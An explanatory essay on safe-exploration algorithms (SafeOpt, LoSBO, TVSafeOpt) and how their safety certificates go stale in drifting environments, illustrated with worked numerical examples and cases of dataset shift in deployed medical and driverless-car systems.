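# When safety certificates go out of date: cautious learning agents in changing environments

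## What does a pessimistic learner certify, and what does it take for granted?

Safe exploration is the branch of machine learning concerned with agents that learn by trial and error when some trials could do harm. An agent is any program that chooses actions and learns from the results, such as software that tunes a drone's controller, sets the current in a medical implant or picks films for a subscriber. It can learn what an action does only by trying it or something similar, and one bad trial may do too much harm. Some methods therefore use a pessimistic learner, which judges each option by the worst outcome that is plausible given its data and acts only if that outcome is acceptable. In effect, it issues certificates, which are statements, derived from data and assumptions, that an action or state is safe with at least a stated probability.

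But machines wear out, users change their habits and opponents adapt. In a non-stationary environment, the same action in the same situation can have different consequences at different times, so last month's certificate may describe conditions that no longer exist. A certificate is stale if the agent still relies on it after the world has changed in a way that may invalidate its conclusion. We need to know what goes into a certificate to understand how it becomes stale and whether an agent can renew it without taking reckless risks.

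### Optimism for learning, pessimism for safety

Suppose a factory machine has two speeds. The operator knows from long use that the first yields 5 units an hour. The second has had only a few short trials, and based on that data it could plausibly yield anywhere from 2 to 9. An optimistic learner judges each option by its best plausible outcome, so it compares 5 with 9 and tries the second speed. If that speed really yields 3, further measurements lower the estimate of 9, and the learner returns to the first speed after a few hours of reduced output. Many learning algorithms build on optimism because acting on an overestimate produces the data that correct it.

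A pessimistic learner compares 5 with 2 and keeps its current speed. If the second speed would actually yield 8, the learner never finds out, because only a trial could raise the estimate. This is a poor way to learn when a bad trial means only a few slow hours. But if a yield below 3 means the machine is jamming, and a jam wrecks it, the optimist's experiment could destroy the machine, and the pessimist's refusal looks sensible.

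An agent can be pessimistic about safety and optimistic about exploration. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) combines the two for drones and racing cars whose dynamics the agent has to learn while moving. The agent keeps a set of all the models that fit its data. Its plan must respect the safety constraints under every model in the set, but it only has to reach an informative state under at least one of them. If the vehicle moves as predicted, the agent gets the measurement it planned for, and if it doesn't, the prediction error also gives the agent information about the dynamics.

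The right amounts of pessimism and optimism have to be found by experiment. In a simulated cart-pole task, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) found that a heavier penalty for model uncertainty made the agent satisfy its constraints consistently, without much loss of performance. In a separate test, a moderate amount of optimism worked best, avoiding both too little exploration and too much. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to correct over-caution by using optimistic estimates of both reward and safety cost in its exploration policy. This encourages safe behaviour, but an optimistic estimate can understate the safety cost, so it can't certify that the policy is safe.

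### From measurements to a lower bound

The safety margin of an action is its distance from the safety limit, and a negative margin means the action is unsafe. For example, a sensor might measure the margin of a machine at one fixed setting, with random error that has a standard deviation of 0.2. If 100 independent readings average 0.5, the standard error of that average is 0.2/√100 = 0.02, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings.

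A confidence interval is a range computed from data by a rule that captures the true value with at least a stated probability. Two standard errors on either side of the average give an interval from 0.46 to 0.54. A pessimistic learner uses the lower bound, 0.46, and certifies the setting because that bound is above zero. If the noise is normally distributed, a lower bound computed this way exceeds the true margin only about 2 per cent of the time.

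That covers one setting, but an agent choosing among thousands cannot take 100 readings of each, and it must not try some of them at all. It has to estimate the values at unmeasured settings from readings at nearby ones, and to know how uncertain those estimates are. The usual tool is the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The user supplies a kernel, a formula k(x, x′) for how strongly the values at two settings x and x′ vary together, typically less the further apart the settings are. Given noisy readings, standard linear algebra then gives every setting a prediction μ(x), which is a weighted combination of the readings, and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near measured settings and large far from them. The confidence interval is μ(x) ± βσ(x), where the multiplier β sets how cautious the agent is. For the machine above, with a prior standard deviation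 of 1 and β = 2, the Gaussian process gives the same lower bound of 0.46.

### SafeOpt

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, built SafeOpt on this model, and a large family of later methods descends from it. The task is to find the setting with the highest value of an unknown function f while never trying one whose value lies below a limit h. The margin of a setting x is therefore f(x) − h. (Later variants separate the reward from the safety constraints.)

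The algorithm needs somewhere to start, so the user supplies an initial safe set, which may hold a single setting. The user also supplies a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast f can change from one setting to the next. SafeOpt then repeats a short cycle:

1. It updates the Gaussian process and computes a lower bound ℓ(x) and an upper bound u(x) for each setting.
2. It certifies a new setting x′ if some setting x that is already in the safe set satisfies ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between the two. With a lower bound of 0.46 on the margin and a function that changes by at most 0.1 per notch of a dial, everything up to four notches away qualifies, since even there the margin is at least 0.06.
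3. Within the safe set it picks out the expanders. An expander is a setting whose upper bound, if it proved true, would certify at least one setting outside the safe set.
4. It also picks out the maximisers, the settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound anywhere in the safe set. Any of these could still be the best.
5. Among the expanders and maximisers together it measures the setting with the widest interval, u(x) − ℓ(x).

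SafeOpt uses pessimistic estimates to determine which settings the agent may try, and optimistic estimates to choose which of those are worth trying. The safe set grows outwards from its starting point as each new certificate supports the next, so SafeOpt will not reach a good region that lies beyond a strip of unsafe settings. Sui and colleagues therefore give a guarantee only for the best setting that can be reached safely. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and the algorithm identifies a setting within a chosen tolerance of that reachable best within a bounded number of steps.

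Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB, an optimistic algorithm that always tries the setting with the highest upper bound. One application used recorded film ratings, with the average rating as the lower limit. For one user, both algorithms started from *Return of the Jedi*. SafeOpt's first four suggestions all scored above the limit, while GP-UCB had fallen below it by its fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*. The other application used recordings of muscle activity in rats with spinal injuries, where a bad choice of electrodes is often painful. GP-UCB quickly broke the limit there, while SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable set.

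Comparisons like these need to measure both performance and safety. Regret is the total reward lost compared with a stated benchmark, such as the best safe policy at each moment. A method can eventually find an excellent setting and still have high regret, because expanding the safe region may take many poor trials. *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2024) starts from this difficulty. Constraint violation is the total amount by which the agent exceeded its safety limits, and it depends on whether time spent inside the limits can offset time spent outside them. If an agent exceeds a limit by 2 on Monday and stays 2 inside it on Tuesday, its violation is 2 when each day is counted separately and zero when the days are netted. When actions also change the situation in which the agent acts next, the usual model is the constrained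 Markov decision process, which has states, actions, probabilities for moving between states, a reward and one or more costs. The agent seeks the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a budget. An expected cost is an average, so the budget alone does not rule out a disastrous single run. As Prajapat and colleagues point out, methods for these processes also typically ensure safety only for the final policy, not during the trials that led to it.

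### Guarantees that fail in a fixed world

SafeOpt's theorem depends on β, which sets the width of the confidence intervals. The two standard errors in the machine example are enough for one setting examined once. SafeOpt needs intervals that hold for all settings and all steps together, which takes a larger multiplier, and the formula that Sui and colleagues used contains a constant of 300. Bounds that wide can stop exploration altogether, so programmers have used a round number instead. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found β fixed at 2, 3 or 4 in published work and knew of no implementation that used the theoretical bound. The theorem no longer applies when β is chosen this way.

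They then measured how often this leads to unsafe choices by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 artificial functions that did not change over time. With β = 2, SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting in 3.95 per cent of runs on average, and in 28.62 per cent on the worst function. The second figure matters more because a user has one machine, not an average of a hundred, and the theorem's guarantee applies to each function separately.

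Fiedler and colleagues recommend a newer formula that gives a valid bound and can be computed from the data. With correct inputs, it produced no unsafe trials. One input is B, an upper limit on the function's norm in the space of functions that the kernel defines. The norm is roughly a measure of how large and wiggly the function is. For the machine setting, with an allowed failure probability of 1 per cent, the formula gives a multiplier of about 5 plus B. The lower bound falls from 0.46 to 0.38 if B is 1 and to 0.20 if B is 10, and if B is 20 it certifies practically nothing.

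| SafeOpt with | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe trial | The same, worst function |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% |
| B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% |

In these results from Fiedler and colleagues, setting B too low is dangerous, setting it too high stops the agent from acting, and even the correct value keeps it from starting in almost a third of runs. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) stress in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that there is no known way to work B out from what an engineer knows about a plant. Not all newer methods have removed the need to know it. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), for example, still assumes that the norm is known.

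Fiedler and colleagues propose a method, LoSBO, that does without B. It certifies settings using only the latest reading, from which it subtracts a bound on the noise and the Lipschitz allowance for distance. The Gaussian process is used only to suggest what to try next, so a bad model can hurt performance but not safety. In the same tests, LoSBO made no unsafe trials, failed to start in 0.018 per cent of runs and found better settings than SafeOpt did. However, it was given a Lipschitz constant computed from the true function, which no real user has. Still, engineers can often say how fast a quantity may change and how noisy a sensor is, so somebody can check these assumptions.

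### Certificates without an expiry date

SafeOpt and LoSBO both also assume that earlier evidence stays valid. For each setting, SafeOpt keeps only the overlap between the new confidence interval and all the earlier ones. Suppose the machine's first interval runs from 0.46 to 0.54 and a later one from 0.40 to 0.50. The overlap runs from 0.46 to 0.50, so the upper bound has fallen but the lower bound has not. Because lower bounds can only stay the same or rise, the safe set never loses a setting once it has been added, and the algorithm never withdraws a certificate.

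Taking the overlap of the intervals is sound if the environment doesn't change. With high probability, every interval contains the true value, so their overlap does too. But this assumes that the true value stays the same. If the margin was 0.50 when the first interval was computed and 0.42 when the second was, both intervals can have been correct at the time even though their overlap excludes the machine's current margin.

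A standard Gaussian process does not show when its data are out of date either. It ignores when readings were taken, so one from the first day counts as much as one from this morning. With a fixed kernel, σ(x) depends on the number and location of the readings, but not on their values. New readings that contradict old ones therefore shift the prediction without widening the interval.

LoSBO drops the overlap but keeps its effect, because each new safe set is the old one plus additions. The model set of Prajapat and colleagues has the same effect, because it admits only models that fit every confidence bound computed so far. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*, had pointed to the assumption years earlier, noting that if safety does not change with time, the predicted safe region can only grow or stay the same. Li, Zagorowska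 and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, warn that carrying an old safe set forward can lead to unsafe decisions, and they let their own safe set shrink. In robotics and control, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, describe how to treat stale data as the core question for optimisation over time.

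The original experiments could not have exposed the problem, because synthetic functions, stored film ratings and recorded muscle responses stay the same however long the algorithm runs. On a real machine, SafeOpt's rule for choosing trials makes the problem somewhat worse, because the agent is slowest to re-test the settings it has measured most. The rule picks the candidate with the widest interval, and intervals can only narrow, so a setting with 100 readings and an interval 0.08 wide is not measured again until every other candidate's interval is at least as narrow.

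## How does an action certified as safe become dangerous?

A certified action's safety margin can fall below zero for several reasons. Some leave clear traces in the data the agent collects anyway, while others leave hardly any.

### What changes, and how much of it the agent sees

Wear changes a machine gradually. Operators of particle accelerators find good settings in special tuning sessions, then use them for days or weeks. Performance often deteriorates as components and their surroundings change, and Zhang, Song and Huang (2022), in *An optimization method to compensate accelerator performance drifts*, note that the causes are not always known. Operators measure performance as they go, so they can see it decline at the setting in use, although the decline may take a while to stand out from the noise. They can't see a decline at a setting that they certified last month and have not used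 since. Zhang and colleagues propose a tuning method that gives older measurements less weight. It relies on an estimate of how fast the machine drifts, and they advise against using it where the risks are high.

A fault can change conditions within seconds. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo runs a driverless taxi service. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a confirmation check before they cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed some answers. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that cars froze mid-ride across the city. A car's camera shows a dark signal immediately, but none of its sensors show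 how many other cars are waiting for an answer.

Sometimes the equipment stays the same but the users change. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, give the example of the "Angelina Jolie effect", in which publicity about the actress led more women to ask for genetic testing for breast cancer. A model trained on earlier patients is then used on people with fewer symptoms, or none. The incoming records show that the patients are different, but not whether the model now makes more mistakes. It may separate high risk from low risk just as well in the new group. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore propose a test that raises an alarm only when the model's error has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. The test needs the true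 outcomes of at least some cases, and in medicine those outcomes can arrive late.

People also adapt to the rules applied to them. When the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid introduced new billing codes and payment categories for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight, and recorded mortality among these patients fell. A model trained on the old records would have given misleading results on the new ones. The jump in cases was obvious, but the lower mortality could have meant either better care or milder cases under the same label. Unlike the hospitals, a fraudster probing a payment filter is a real opponent, and his adaptation is harder to notice. He has every reason to use transactions that the filter certifies as safe and to keep the usual statistics looking normal, so financial losses may be the first sign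 of the fraud.

Finally, an agent can change its surroundings by acting. Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms seemed to improve radiologists' performance in early studies, but some later analyses found that they did worse with it. Finlayson and colleagues give this as a case of over-reliance on automation. The software's output would not reveal such a change, because the marks look the same whether or not the radiologist is still paying attention. Detecting it requires comparing radiologists who use the software with others who don't. Full automation can remove that check as well. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals can no longer run their usual discrepancy audits once radiologists stop reporting the images, and suggests re-reading a random sample of those the AI called normal. During the San Francisco blackout,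 some robotaxis physically blocked other robotaxis, according to an article from Stanford CIS, a research centre for internet law.

### Why more data can make matters worse

The machine setting described earlier had 100 readings with an average of 0.5 and a noise standard deviation of 0.2, which gave a lower bound of 0.46. Suppose a part cracks overnight and the true margin drops to −0.1. Every trial now does harm, but the certificate still stands, so the agent keeps using the setting and adds each new reading to the old ones.

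After n harmful trials, the expected average of all the readings is (50 − 0.1n)/(100 + n). The lower bound is two standard errors below that, and two standard errors are now 0.4/√(100 + n). The bound therefore reaches zero when

50 − 0.1n = 0.4√(100 + n).

At n = 410 the left side is 9.0 and the right side is 9.03, so the agent needs about 410 harmful trials before it withdraws the certificate. After the first 100 of them, its confidence interval runs from 0.17 to 0.23. The additional data have made the agent more certain, since this interval is narrower than the one before the crack, but it contains neither the old margin nor the new one.

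A longer record of safe operation lengthens the delay. With 1,000 old readings instead of 100, the agent needs about 4,700 harmful trials, because it takes about five new readings of −0.1 to cancel each old reading of 0.5.

Now suppose the agent keeps only its last 20 measurements. Each harmful reading replaces an old one and lowers the average by 0.6/20 = 0.03, while two standard errors stay at 0.4/√20 = 0.089. After k harmful trials the lower bound is 0.5 − 0.03k − 0.089, which drops below zero at the 14th trial. In practice, noise would shift this figure by a trial or two, and the figure of 410 by tens of trials.

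| Readings kept | Two standard errors before the change | Lower bound before the change | Dial notches certified on either side | Harmful trials before withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, starting from 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.49 | 4 | about 4,700 |
| All, starting from 100 | 0.040 | 0.46 | 4 | about 410 |
| Last 20 | 0.089 | 0.41 | 4 | 14 |
| Last 10 | 0.126 | 0.37 | 3 | 7 |
| Last 5 | 0.179 | 0.32 | 3 | 3 |

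The notches column again assumes that the margin changes by at most 0.1 per notch. A window of 20 still certifies four notches, with only 0.01 to spare, but a window of 10 certifies only three.

Settings with small margins are affected more. A window of 20 readings gives an interval more than twice as wide as 100 readings would, and it stays that wide however long the machine runs. If a setting has a constant margin of 0.1, the agent almost always certifies it from 100 readings. When the agent uses only the last 20, chance alone leaves the setting uncertified about 40 per cent of the time. If those 20 readings also have to cover five settings, each gets four, and the agent can rarely certify anything with a margin much below 0.2, so it forgoes many safe actions.

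Hospital data show a similar trade-off. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts deaths on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals. They updated it with between 7 and 270 days of recent records, and also with all the records to date. Using the last 60 days worked best, but the model had already learned from records going back to 2010, so this does not show that 60 days are enough to build one. The model also performed worse at academic hospitals as they added more records from community hospitals during retraining.

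### Wrong, expired or out of range

If the machine jams at a certified setting, a crack is only one possible cause. The sensor may always have read 0.6 too high, in which case the certificate was wrong from the start. Or the certificate may still be right for the material used in the tests, but the operator has since loaded a thicker one.

The remedy depends on which of these happened. An engineer can start by repeating the original trials with the original material and a sensor she trusts. If the setting proves safe, the certificate is sound and someone has used it outside its range. If it proves unsafe, she has to find out whether the old readings were ever correct. If they were, the certificate has expired and new readings can replace it. If the sensor was faulty, more readings from it will only make the agent more confident in the wrong answer.

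A model can become less reliable over time. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms per 100 patients in 2017–2019 than in its original period. An AI system for diagnosing cataracts became less accurate because of where doctors used it. According to Finlayson and colleagues, its accuracy was more than 98 per cent in a pilot study but less than 89 per cent in a trial across several Chinese hospitals.

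Some real cases fit more than one category. Waymo says its confirmation checks worked in smaller outages, so the December blackout took them outside the range where they were known to work. But the company also says it introduced the checks during its early deployment and is now adapting them to its current scale. To that extent, the growth of its service had also made them out of date.

### The sepsis alert that Michigan switched off

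The best-known real-world case involves the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018 by Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the chance of developing sepsis within six hours, and the University of Michigan's hospital alerted staff when the score reached 6. Hospitals relied on the model on the basis of past data, much as they would rely on a safety certificate, although it is not a pessimistic learner and issues no formal certificates.

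In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital turned the alerts off. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attributed the decision to the pandemic, which they said had fundamentally changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of them chaired the committee that made the decision. Their explanation is plausible because COVID-19 also causes fever, but their letter gives no measurements to support it.

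In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared sepsis alerts three weeks before each hospital's first COVID-19 case with those three weeks after. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. Daily alerts rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363, although the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients.

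These figures confirm that the nurses were right about the number of alerts, but they do not show that the alerts were wrong, because Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy. The hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so their remaining patients were sicker on average, and even a perfect model would have flagged a larger share of them. Cancellations alone can't increase the number of alerts, so the extra ones must have come from patients who were newly arrived or getting worse. Many of these patients were gravely ill, since more than a quarter of COVID-19 inpatients in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Karandeep Singh, the committee's chair, said in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that sicker patients and a failing model were both possible explanations.

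The model had also performed badly at Michigan before the pandemic. A common measure of such models is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it, which is 0.5 for a coin toss. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists 0.63 for Michigan, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan figure comes from patients admitted in 2018 and 2019. The model missed two-thirds of their sepsis cases, according to DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*. One probable reason is that it counted antibiotics as a warning sign, although doctors often prescribe them because they already suspect an infection. When researchers used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, the model did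 no better than a coin toss, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing* (2024).

So the most famous example of an expired model was wrong, at least in part, from the start, and it is unknown whether it also got worse in 2020. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that Michigan resumed using the original model for live alerts after the shutdown, then moved to a new version, which was in place by November 2024. At Michigan, the new version has an AUROC of 0.82. At a threshold that catches 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 per cent of the patients it flags develop sepsis.

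A more recent case is better evidence of expiry, because the researchers measured accuracy as well as the number of alarms. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system that reads mammograms and recommends which women to recall for further examination. They set its threshold on data from 2016, then ran it at 12 London screening sites in the winter of 2023–24 without letting it affect any woman's care. After about two weeks it was recommending recall for 11.3 per cent of women at one screening service and 12.3 per cent at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 per cent.

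The system still ranked the images as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 on both old and new data, although the new figure rests on only 73 cancers. Its threshold, however, had gone out of date. Kelly and colleagues point to newer X-ray machines, human readers who now recalled fewer healthy women, and a different mix of patients. In their older data, one newer machine had already produced a recall rate of 10.9 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent for its predecessor. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, another AI system flagged nearly a third fewer mammograms when each device had its own threshold, which supports the first explanation.

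Kelly and colleagues raised the threshold, and the recall rates at the two services fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent. They had aimed to stay within two percentage points of the first human reader's rate, which was now 4.7 per cent at both services, so the second service was still well above target. They had used the recall rate as a proxy because cancer outcomes were not yet available, and the mix of patients varied so much from week to week that drift was hard to detect.

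## How long can a certificate be trusted while the world drifts?

The certificates described so far have no expiry date. An engineer who knows roughly how fast a machine wears can add one, because gradual wear reduces the safety margin at a limited rate. She needs a drift bound, which is an assumed upper limit on how much the safety margin can change in one time step.

### From a drift bound to an expiry date

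If a margin can change by at most 0.02 per step, the machine setting whose margin had a lower bound of 0.46 still has a margin of at least 0.46 − 0.02n after n steps without a new reading. This bound reaches zero at n = 23, so the agent can rely on the certificate for 23 steps and then has to renew it.

The agent certified other settings only because they are close to this one, and their certificates expire sooner. If the margin changes by at most 0.1 per notch of the dial, a setting d notches away stays certified for (0.46 − 0.1d)/0.02 steps. That gives 18 steps at one notch, 13 at two, 8 at three and 3 at four. Without new readings, the safe set shrinks from the edges.

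This calculation treats the 100 readings behind the lower bound as if the agent took them all at once. If it takes one reading per step, the oldest is 99 steps old, and the margin may have moved by almost 2 since then. An average of the last k readings can be wrong by 0.4/√k because of noise (two standard errors), and by another 0.01(k − 1) because of drift, since the readings are on average (k − 1)/2 steps old. The total error is smallest with seven readings, at 0.21. If those seven average 0.5, the lower bound is 0.29 and the certificate lasts 14 steps instead of 23. A setting with a true margin of 0.1 would seldom qualify, even if the agent tested it at every step. Halving the drift bound reduces the smallest total error only to 0.17.

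Setting an expiry date for a certificate requires a limit on how much the world can change at each step. An assumed limit on the total change over the whole period, called a variation budget, isn't enough. Drift of 0.02 per step adds up to 2 over 100 steps, but a budget of 2 also allows a single jump of 2, which would use up the machine's margin at once. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) aims to satisfy slowly changing constraints at every step, so it assumes a limit on the change between consecutive steps. Without one, a large abrupt change may make safety impossible to guarantee.

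How long a certificate can be trusted also depends on whether successive changes cancel out. In their work on particle accelerators, Zhang and colleagues model drift as a random walk, in which upward and downward steps partly offset each other, so the standard deviation of the total change grows only with the square root of the elapsed time. If 0.02 is the standard deviation of one step rather than its maximum, the machine's lower bound after n steps is 0.5 − 0.04√(n + 1), which stays above zero for 155 steps. But wear is mostly in one direction. If a part loses 0.02 at every step, the true margin reaches zero after 25 steps, and an agent that assumed a random walk would trust the setting for another 130.

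### TVSafeOpt

Li and colleagues built a drift bound into SafeOpt, the algorithm that expands a safe set outwards from a safe starting point. Their version is called TVSafeOpt, with TV standing for "time-varying". The user supplies a limit Lₓ on how fast the reward and the safety margins change from one setting to the next, and a limit L(t) on how much any of them can change between step t and step t + 1. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

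1. It takes the previous confidence interval for each setting and widens it by L(t − 1) at both ends.
2. It computes a new interval from a Gaussian process and keeps only the overlap between the two.
3. It certifies a setting x′ if, for every safety constraint, some setting x in the previous safe set satisfies ℓ(x) − Lₓ·d(x, x′) − L(t) ≥ 0, where ℓ(x) is the lower end of the overlap and d is the distance.
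4. It stops if no setting qualifies.
5. Otherwise it chooses which setting to measure in the same way as SafeOpt.

The widening fixes how SafeOpt handles old evidence. In the earlier example, SafeOpt's overlap of 0.46 to 0.50 excluded the machine's current margin of 0.42. The margin drifts by at most 0.02 per step, so it takes at least four steps to fall from 0.50 to 0.42. By then TVSafeOpt has widened the first interval from 0.46–0.54 to 0.38–0.62. The widened interval overlaps the later one from 0.40 to 0.50, which includes 0.42.

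Subtracting the extra L(t) in the third step gives one step of notice, since a setting with a margin of at least L(t) will still be safe at the next step. The proof that a certified setting is safe now does not need this subtraction, which shortens the machine's certificate from 23 steps to 22.

Because lower bounds can now fall, any setting can lose its certificate, including the ones the agent started from. The safe set may become empty because no setting is safe any more, or because the bounds are too cautious to show that one is. In either case the algorithm stops, but the machine may still be running, so its operator needs a plan for when this happens.

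Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting in every safe set satisfies every constraint at all times. This holds even if the world never stops changing and the agent does not detect the changes. But the theorem assumes that Lₓ and L(t) are correct for every setting, that the noise is well behaved, and that the user knows B, the limit on the function's norm. Knowing B is also a problem in a fixed world. The starting settings must be safe too, and the algorithm assumes they have an initial margin of at least L(0).

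The confidence intervals also have to be wide enough to hold jointly for all settings and steps. Their multiplier is B + σ√(2(I + 1 + ln(1/δ))), where σ is the scale of the noise and I measures the most the agent could have learned from its readings so far. In a drifting world there is always something new to learn. *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (Mandl and Kekkonen, 2026) derives an upper limit on I that grows roughly in proportion to time under persistent drift. If I grows that fast, the multiplier grows with the square root of time, and certificates become harder to obtain the longer the agent runs. The paper also shows that an optimistic algorithm can use a constant multiplier, but that result concerns reward, where an agent can make up for a bad choice later, and a safety guarantee has to hold at every step.

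The theorem about performance is weaker. It applies only once the problem has stopped changing. TVSafeOpt then finds a nearly optimal setting within a bounded number of steps. The proof shows that the intervals of all the settings that might be best eventually become narrow enough to compare. In a fixed world this takes a finite number of readings, because each reading stays informative. While the world drifts, an interval widens again whenever the agent measures another setting, and the best setting may move, so the agent may never finish the comparison.

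Even then, the guarantee covers only settings that the agent could reach with an extra safety allowance equal to the sum of all the L(t). At 0.02 per step, this sum reaches 1.0 after 50 steps, twice the machine's original margin, and the guarantee then covers little beyond the starting settings. Mandl and Kekkonen give an upper bound on average regret that doesn't require a stationary period. For a common smooth kernel, it scales with the fourth root of the drift rate, apart from logarithmic factors, so making the drift 16 times slower only halves the bound. Actual regret may be lower.

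### How a kernel over time ages data

TVSafeOpt's Gaussian process has a second way of making old data count for less. Its kernel multiplies the usual term for the distance between two settings by a term for the time between two readings:

k = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2s²) · exp(−(t − t′)²/2τ²).

The time length-scale τ determines how quickly readings lose relevance. In a synthetic test, Li and colleagues set it to 15 steps for the safety constraint. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent takes a single noiseless reading of 1.0 for the safety margin. After n steps, the correlation between the margin at the time of the reading and the current margin is r = exp(−n²/450). The predicted margin has fallen from 1.0 to r, because a Gaussian process without fresh data returns toward its prior mean. Its standard deviation has grown from 0 to √(1 − r²), so the two-standard-deviation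 lower bound is r − 2√(1 − r²).

That bound is 0.86 after one step, 0.58 after three, 0.30 after five and 0.01 after seven. At the eighth step it is −0.13, so the certificate lapses after seven steps. A standard Gaussian process would keep the bound at 1.0 indefinitely.

The certificate lapsed without a new reading, as an agent needs it to for settings it hasn't visited lately. But the expiry date depends on the user's choice of τ, not on any observed change. In this example, doubling τ to 30 doubles the lifetime to 14 steps. The kernel also determines which changes are plausible under the model. With a length-scale of 15, the standard deviation of the change in one step is about 0.07. The cracked part in the earlier example lowered the margin by 0.6 overnight, which is nine standard deviations, so the model would assign almost no probability to such an event.

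### What the simulations found

In the synthetic test, the safe region is a disc that slides back and forth once every 50 steps. In the run that Li and colleagues illustrate, the agent starts from a single safe setting with a margin of 0.91. According to their formula, this setting is unsafe from the 18th to the 32nd step of every cycle. SafeOpt kept it in the safe set throughout, while TVSafeOpt had removed it at both unsafe steps shown, 30 and 170. A third method, which restarts its exploration when it detects a change, classified the setting as unsafe at step 30 but not at step 170.

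Over five runs from different starting sets, TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 99.99 per cent fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's. They covered 21.0 per cent less of the truly safe region, but cumulative regret was 66.9 per cent lower. TVSafeOpt probably did better on both safety and regret because SafeOpt's model has no time input and had to fit a single function to readings taken when the disc was in different places. By the published formulas, the best setting is always at the origin and always safe, which made the test easier. The result therefore shows that TVSafeOpt can follow a moving safe region, but not that it can follow a moving optimum.

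The other test simulates a station where three gas compressors share the load. The agent chooses the flow through each one and tries to meet demand with as little power as possible. Each compressor has a minimum and a maximum safe flow, and these limits shift from day to day with the compressor head, the energy the machine must give each kilogram of gas. Demand also changes, and wear gradually raises power consumption.

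Over ten runs, TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 70.4 per cent fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's, but covered 39.3 per cent less of the truly safe region. This time regret was 42.1 per cent higher. The reward changed considerably between steps, and an agent confined to a smaller safe set found it harder to keep up with those changes.

In both tests, Li and colleagues counted unsafe settings that the agent had certified, not harmful trials. The numbers can differ because the agent tries only one setting per step. Under the theorem, the safe sets should, with high probability, contain no unsafe settings. TVSafeOpt's safe sets still contained some in the compressor test, so that simulation can't have met all the theorem's assumptions.

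### Who supplies the drift bound?

One way to obtain a drift bound is to record a system's performance over a long period in which nobody adjusts it, as Zhang and colleagues suggest for accelerators. They estimated the drift rate of a storage ring at Stanford this way before they let their algorithm tune it. The recording shows how one setting drifts under the conditions of that period, but TVSafeOpt needs a limit that applies to every setting and to conditions that have not occurred yet.

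A drift bound that holds for every setting can be much looser than the agent needs for the settings it uses. In the synthetic test, the margin changes by at most about 0.1 per step at the starting setting, but by almost 0.4 in a far corner of the search space. A drift bound of 0.4 would end the starting setting's certificate after two steps, even though the agent has no reason to visit that corner.

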